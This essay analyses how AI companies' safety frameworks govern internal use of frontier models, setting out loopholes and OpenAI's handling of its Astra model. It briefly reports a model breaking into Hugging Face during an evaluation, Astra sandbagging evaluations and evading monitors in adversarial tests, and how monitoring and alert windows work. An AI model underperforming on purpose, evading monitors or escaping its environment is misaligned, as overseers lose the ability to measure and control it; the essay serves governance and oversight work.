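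OpenAI could have avoided most of the dispute by rewriting one sentence in its framework. For example, the framework could require the company's leadership to approve a misalignment report before more than 100 employees use a model rated High in cybersecurity, unless validated tests show that the model lacks long-range autonomy. The number is arbitrary, and headcount is an imperfect measure of scale, but everyone would know when the duty began and what to do if the autonomy tests were inconclusive. OpenAI had only proxy tests for GPT-5.3-Codex, so it would have needed an approved report before more than 100 employees used the model.

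OpenAI could have stated the opposite rule just as clearly, with the duty applying only after tests had shown long-range autonomy. That rule would have been weaker, but the Midas Project could have criticised it in April 2025 without first having to establish what it meant.

### One model over twelve weeks

An invented example shows how much of the difference comes from the design and how much from the wording. A company plans to release model C as a coding product. At the start of week 1, twelve testers begin using it outside the isolated research environment. At the start of week 4, the company rates it High in cybersecurity, but its tests of long-range autonomy are inconclusive. At the start of week 5, 2,000 employees begin using it as a coding agent with access to the company's source code. At the start of week 12, the company releases it to customers.

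The table compares OpenAI's current framework, the same framework with the rewritten sentence, and a hypothetical internal tier. The internal tier begins when any employee uses a model outside isolation. It requires alignment tests, approval by a named safety officer, and monitoring of all tool use. Before more than 100 employees can use the model, the officer must approve it again, and the monitor must be able to stop a session. With this tier, the ordinary capability levels still determine security and release safeguards.

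| Start of | Current framework | Framework with the rewritten sentence | Separate internal tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1: twelve testers, no rating | Capability tests, if this already counts as deployment | The same | Alignment tests, the officer's approval and monitoring |
| Week 4: High in cybersecurity | High security controls | High security controls | The tier's existing duties, plus High security controls |
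| Week 5: 2,000 employees | Misalignment safeguards according to the Midas Project, but not according to OpenAI | An approved misalignment report | A second approval and a monitor that can stop sessions |
| Week 12: release | Misuse safeguards for customers, with the internal duty still in dispute | Misuse safeguards for customers, with the misalignment safeguards still in place for staff | Misuse safeguards for customers, with the tier still applying to staff |

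The current framework is unclear even about when the company has to test model C. OpenAI tests every covered model "prior to deployment". The framework covers models planned for release, which suggests a deadline of week 12. It also covers significant agents that stay inside the company, which suggests that internal use can count as deployment, so the deadline could be week 5 or even week 1. In the example, the company has a rating by week 4. If it finished testing in week 11 instead, 2,000 employees would have used an unrated model for six weeks, and the company could argue that it was on schedule.

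The disagreement in the GPT-5.3-Codex case arises again in week 5. From then until release, 2,000 people use the model for seven weeks, or 14,000 person-weeks of work on the company's code. An engineer could not tell from the current wording whether this work required misalignment safeguards, but could tell under either of the other two sets of rules by checking the number of users and whether the company had given the necessary approval.

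The rewritten sentence therefore makes the duties as clear in week 5 as the separate tier does. The tier is still clearer in the first weeks, when twelve people are using a model that nobody has rated. Its duties start when a colleague begins using the model outside isolation, an event employees can see. The company could add an entry for unrated models to its existing levels, with duties that start at the same point, but an author who begins with a table of capability levels can easily forget to include one.

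Extended safety levels make the duties clearer after a model is released, because one document and one group of decision-makers cover both employees and customers. A separate internal-use tier has to state that it still applies to staff after release. Otherwise, an engineer might reasonably assume that a model approved for the public no longer needs special monitoring inside the company.

The tier also needs a rule for disagreements between its safety officer and the people who approve releases. Suppose model C gets around a restriction in week 10 and the officer suspends employees' access, much as OpenAI did with its long-running model in July. The release committee may already have accepted the misuse safeguards and see no reason to delay. Unless the published text specifies whether the suspension also stops the release, neither the staff nor the public can tell who has the final say.

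## Where each design leaves loopholes

A loophole in a safety framework lets a company use a dangerous model internally without enough protection while still following the framework's text, even when the text is clear. A team may do this in good faith because the text permits it, and the text may permit it because it was written with customers in mind.

Under extended levels, a duty starts when the company finds that a model has reached a level, so the duty does not apply if the finding is late or wrong. A separate tier ties duties to how the company classifies each use, so a convenient classification can also keep a duty from applying. Apart from the case of OpenAI's Astra, the loopholes below are inferences from published texts, and they do not show that any company has exploited one on purpose.

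### Tests that wait for a release

Google's deadline for fully assessing a new model is the model's first external deployment, so a model that Google never releases has no deadline. Google decides whether a later version needs another full assessment only when it plans to deploy that version externally. A research model could therefore go through ten versions inside the company without either rule requiring a full assessment.

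Google's lighter checks during development help, but they look for changes since the last fully assessed version. If a new model has never had a full assessment, Google can compare it only with an older model. Google's rules for accepting risk also depend on assessment results, so they cover models found to have reached a level and models found to have reached none, but not unassessed models.

OpenAI comes closer to closing this gap. Its testing rule covers significant internal agents, and if its forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk during development, OpenAI also selects a version to test at that stage. That early test depends on the company foreseeing the danger, so it could have missed the model that broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said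 the company had not been monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

Even a test done on schedule can put a model at the wrong level. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection in adversarial tests that pushed it to evade the company's monitors. OpenAI also found Astra better aligned overall than its predecessor. For models that underperform on purpose, the Preparedness Framework suggests using better testing methods or assuming a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability, but only as a "potential response".

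A company could fix the timing by tying its full assessment to an internal event, such as the first use outside an isolated environment, and repeating it after a set amount of change. This would only add a date to a familiar kind of rule, since METR lists the timing and frequency of evaluations among the common elements of safety policies, including testing during training and before and after deployment.

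Some laboratory studies can't be finished before people start using the model. Until the results arrive, the company could treat an unrated model as if it were at the highest level it might plausibly have reached. OpenAI did something similar when it rated GPT-5.3-Codex High as a precaution.

OpenAI's framework has another loophole because it covers a new deployment only if the model might reach a threshold whose risks an existing Safeguards Report does not already address. Reusing a report saves a lot of work, but the report may depend on how the previous model behaved. Suppose one High model replaces another and reveals less in its written reasoning, as Astra does compared with GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor would catch less, yet a team could argue that the old report still covered the risk. OpenAI could prevent this by checking that every safeguard in the old report works as well for each new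 model.

### An unwritten top level

OpenAI's table of safeguards lists no protections for models at Critical, but requires the company to halt development until it has specified some. In April 2025, the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that OpenAI had not yet figured out how to respond to Critical capabilities. Google has similar discretion at all its levels, since it may wait until a model has reached a level before deciding on specific safeguards.

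A company that waits to write the standard will write it when it has the most to gain from a low one. By then the model exists, employees may depend on it, and every week of delay costs money. OpenAI's text also sets few conditions for ending the halt. OpenAI must "specify" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, but it also decides what that standard is. The table does not require it to publish the standard or have an outsider review it.

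Developers have a good reason to leave some of this open. Nobody can list the right safeguards for abilities that no model has yet shown, and safeguards chosen years earlier might be expensive and miss the real danger. Anthropic gave much the same reason for no longer defining future safety levels.

A company can still say what happens before it has the final safeguards, even if it cannot predict them or the models they will apply to. It could limit a model at the top level to safety tests in isolation until a board committee has approved a written standard and the company has published it. This default would be expensive because computers and researchers might stand idle, but the expense would give the company a reason to write the standard before it was needed.

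### Who has the last word

Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive, or someone they designate, makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and chooses its chair. The leadership can make decisions without the group, so the group cannot block a decision by delaying it. The leadership could therefore reject a recommendation for stronger internal safeguards, let employees use the model anyway, and still comply with the framework's decision-making rules.

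OpenAI's board can reverse a decision by the company's leadership to overrule the advisory group, and the board's safety committee can ask for reports. But the framework does not require the leadership to notify the committee before overruling the group, so employees might use the model for weeks before the board steps in. The public might never find out, because OpenAI promises to publish its findings only for "major deployments", which may not include a model that stays inside the company.

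Google can change an alert threshold after a model crosses it if the company concludes that the risk is acceptable and that the model is still far from the critical capability level (CCL). This is reasonable if a test has turned out to be too easy, but it also lets Google decide, just after a warning, that a similar model should not trigger one next time.

Someone has to make the final decision, and an advisory group can be wrong. A separate tier would also leave room for this discretion, because the safety officer in charge of it would presumably work for the same chief executive.

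Public disclosure would help more than giving the decision to another employee, and OpenAI's framework already requires it in one case. If a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own safeguards, but only if it acknowledges this publicly, stays more protective than the rival, and judges that overall risk will not meaningfully increase. OpenAI could also promise to disclose any decision to overrule the Safety Advisory Group on internal use, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

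### A permanent home for unreleased models

A separate internal tier will probably have weaker requirements than a release. For example, it may omit filters against misuse because the company has vetted its staff. This makes sense for a few weeks of testing, but a model can stay in the internal tier indefinitely if it cannot meet the release standard or the company does not want rivals to have it. Employees will find more uses for it and ask for more permissions, while the safeguards will still be the ones the company chose for a short trial.

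Internal-use approvals that expire would work better than a deadline for releasing the model. Keeping a dangerous model inside the company is often the right decision, and forcing it out would make matters worse. The company could approve internal use for 90 days at a time, with a stated limit on users and permissions, and require new evidence at each renewal. A model kept inside for a year would need four renewals. The company could also bring in an outside reviewer after the second renewal, when it could no longer call internal use a trial. These numbers are only examples, but any fixed period would stop a temporary approval from becoming permanent without a decision.

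The internal standard does not have to be weaker than the release standard. On August 7, 2026, almost four weeks before customers could use its Astra model, OpenAI began requiring monitoring of all the model's tool use inside the company. It then based its monitoring system for customers on the internal one. For misalignment, at least, a company could make the release standard the minimum for internal use.

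Extended levels can have the same loophole. Google exempts internal deployment from its misuse safeguards with no time limit, so employees could use a model at the cyber CCL for years without those safeguards.

### Calling deployment research

A team might avoid the duties for internal use by describing its work as research. This could be worthwhile at Google, because "further development" requires no deployment safeguards. It would help a team much less under OpenAI's three-stage scheme, because a model in the research stage has to stay in isolation and so could not read Slack messages or edit live code.

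Anthropic's 14-day wait creates the opposite incentive. It restricts capabilities research with a new frontier model, so a team in a hurry would prefer to label its work as something else. OpenAI created a milder version of this incentive in August 2026, when it gave priority to safety and alignment work as it began moving paused Astra workloads into more secure environments. That order was sensible, but many experiments serve two purposes. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and easier to sell.

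Labels matter less if duties depend on facts that the company can check in its records. Kwon and Casper's proposal to regulate systems by what they do is similar. A company could ask whether the model has internet access or staff credentials, and whether anyone keeps its output. If an agent in a "research" project writes code that engineers add to the company's products, the project is at least partly deployment. Someone outside the team should decide borderline cases, because the team has the strongest interest in the answer.

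This fix would put some genuine research under stricter rules, so the requirements for dangerous-capability tests should not interfere with the tests.

### Uses that fall between tiers

If a company has one set of rules for internal deployment and another for release, some uses may fall under neither. The Hugging Face incident arose from an evaluation with reduced safeguards, which was neither a release nor internal deployment in the usual sense.

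Old versions of a model are another likely gap. Suppose a company fixes a model's tendency to get around restrictions shortly before releasing it. The release rules cover the corrected version, but if the internal tier ends at release, employees could keep using an uncorrected version that neither set of rules covers. The people responsible for the tier might not know that a team had kept it.

The company could close most such gaps by listing every version in use and applying the stricter set of duties by default to any unclassified use. OpenAI's monitoring rule for Astra is somewhat similar, because it applies whenever the model uses tools, whatever the purpose. It still leaves a smaller gap, since a model may not need tools to write training data for its successor.

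| Loophole | Where it arises | Repair | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full assessment waits for an external release | Extended levels | Assess before use outside isolation, and treat unrated models cautiously | Employees get new models later |
| The company writes its top-level safeguards after a model gets there | Extended levels | Allow only isolated safety tests until the company publishes a standard | Research may stop for weeks |
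| Leadership overrules its safety advisers | Both designs | Disclose each such decision | Some loss of confidentiality |
| A model stays under a weaker internal standard | Separate tier, and Google's misuse levels | Make approvals expire | Repeated reviews |
| A team calls deployment research | Both designs, wherever research has lighter duties | Base duties on access and on use of the output | Stricter rules for some real research |
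| A use fits neither set of rules | Mainly a separate tier | Apply the stricter duties by default | Extra work for some harmless uses |

### What OpenAI did with Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. It paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and let the others continue. It also promised to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model.

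Eleven days later, OpenAI reported that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It was still delaying its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time the company had paused parts of AI development over safety.

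The two-week pause may not have been a response to Astra's possible Critical rating. In August, OpenAI didn't say when the pause started or ended, and on September 1 it described the pause as covering certain frontier training after the Hugging Face incident in July. Some or all of the two weeks could therefore have come before August 7. The pause also covered only models that OpenAI meant to deploy. For models it intended to keep internal, OpenAI took a different measure immediately after the incident. It stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then decided workload by workload what could resume.

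The new monitoring requirement varied by model and activity and was strictest for Astra, where it covered all tool use. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token (roughly a word or part of one) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false or pause the activity. If both steps take the full time, a dangerous process could run for an hour after the system first detects it. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it covers.

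OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, after introducing new safety and security requirements, but held back some smaller experimental runs. It confirmed the Critical rating four days later and released Astra on September 3. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

### Whether this matched the framework

For a model at Critical, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. Journalists described the requirement in milder terms. Fortune wrote that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at the threshold. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. OpenAI slowed development and paused parts of it, but never stopped work on Astra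 completely.

Whether OpenAI complied depends on when the duty began and what it had to halt. The table gives three possible readings.

| Reading of the duty | When it began | Whether OpenAI complied |
|---|---|---|
| Stop all development once Critical is a serious possibility | August 7 | No, some training continued |
| Stop all development after a confirmed rating | September 1 | Yes, if the safeguards in place by then met a Critical standard |
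| Stop only the work that lacks adequate safeguards | August 7 | Largely, as far as OpenAI's own account shows |

OpenAI's past practice gives some support to the strictest reading. The company had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule that level out, and the same caution would have put Astra at Critical on August 7. But the framework has a separate rule for models that OpenAI only forecasts will reach Critical, which requires additional safeguards during development, not a halt. OpenAI's actions in August fit that rule fairly well.

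It is harder to tell whether OpenAI had specified a Critical standard by September. It had described many safeguards for Astra, such as encryption of the model's saved versions, stronger isolation and monitoring of all tool use, and it judged them sufficient for release. But the framework's appendix gives examples only for the High standard. OpenAI therefore had a Critical standard if a list of measures for one model counts as one, but it had not published a standard that sets out what the next Critical model will need.

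OpenAI probably complied on at least one reasonable reading of the text, and its measures were burdensome, but the same text would have allowed much less. A company could have waited for a confirmed rating, written a short list of safeguards that day, and resumed development the next morning. OpenAI's restraint in August came largely from its own decisions, and different leaders could have decided otherwise under the same text. Outsiders also can't tell what the Safety Advisory Group recommended, because OpenAI did not mention the group in its announcements of August 7 and September 1.

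OpenAI had also planned to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it did not. It set no date for the revision it promised in August, and it appears not to have published one by early December. The framework calls for a review at least once a year, which would have made one due by April 2026, but OpenAI can review the framework without changing the text or publishing the result. The safeguards by stage that it described in November did not amend the framework, so the published row for Critical still lists no protections.

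### Astra under a separate tier

A separate internal tier would have covered employees' use of Astra earlier. Under the tier in the model C example, alignment tests, approval and monitoring would have started as soon as anyone used the model outside isolation. OpenAI introduced some of these steps during the summer. According to the system card, it began requiring Astra models to pass alignment tests before internal use, then spend a period under restricted access before employees could use them more widely as coding agents. The card's section on internal deployment does not give the length of that period or the conditions for ending it. A tier would need to specify both, or the company could end the restricted period whenever it liked.

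The tier would also have made these protections less dependent on a single rating. OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in self-improvement. Only the cyber rating led to specific requirements for internal use, which the system card attributes to Astra's cyber abilities combined with its autonomy. If Astra had been equally autonomous but only moderately good at hacking, the framework's table would have required no misalignment safeguards for employees' use.

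But the tier in the example does not cover training, so it would not have applied to much of what OpenAI did in August, including the two-week pause and the delayed run. OpenAI's Critical level does cover development, and in this respect the extended level suited Astra better. A company with a separate tier would need separate rules for training, such as the safety documentation OpenAI proposed in September, or its riskiest work could go uncovered.

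Either design would also have depended on the quality of the monitoring. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), a review METR published in October, found gaps in the coverage of OpenAI's internal monitoring as of July 21, before the changes announced in August. A rule that requires monitoring should therefore state how much of a model's activity the monitors must cover and who checks that they do.

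The evidence OpenAI published on September 1 for Astra's Critical rating came from its own evaluation, which combined automated benchmarks with expert-led tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a second version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on this version than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test.

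OpenAI published these results two days before it released Astra. For a model used only inside the company, there might be no public results. OpenAI's framework provides for independent testing only when the company decides that a deployment warrants it and such testing is "available and feasible".
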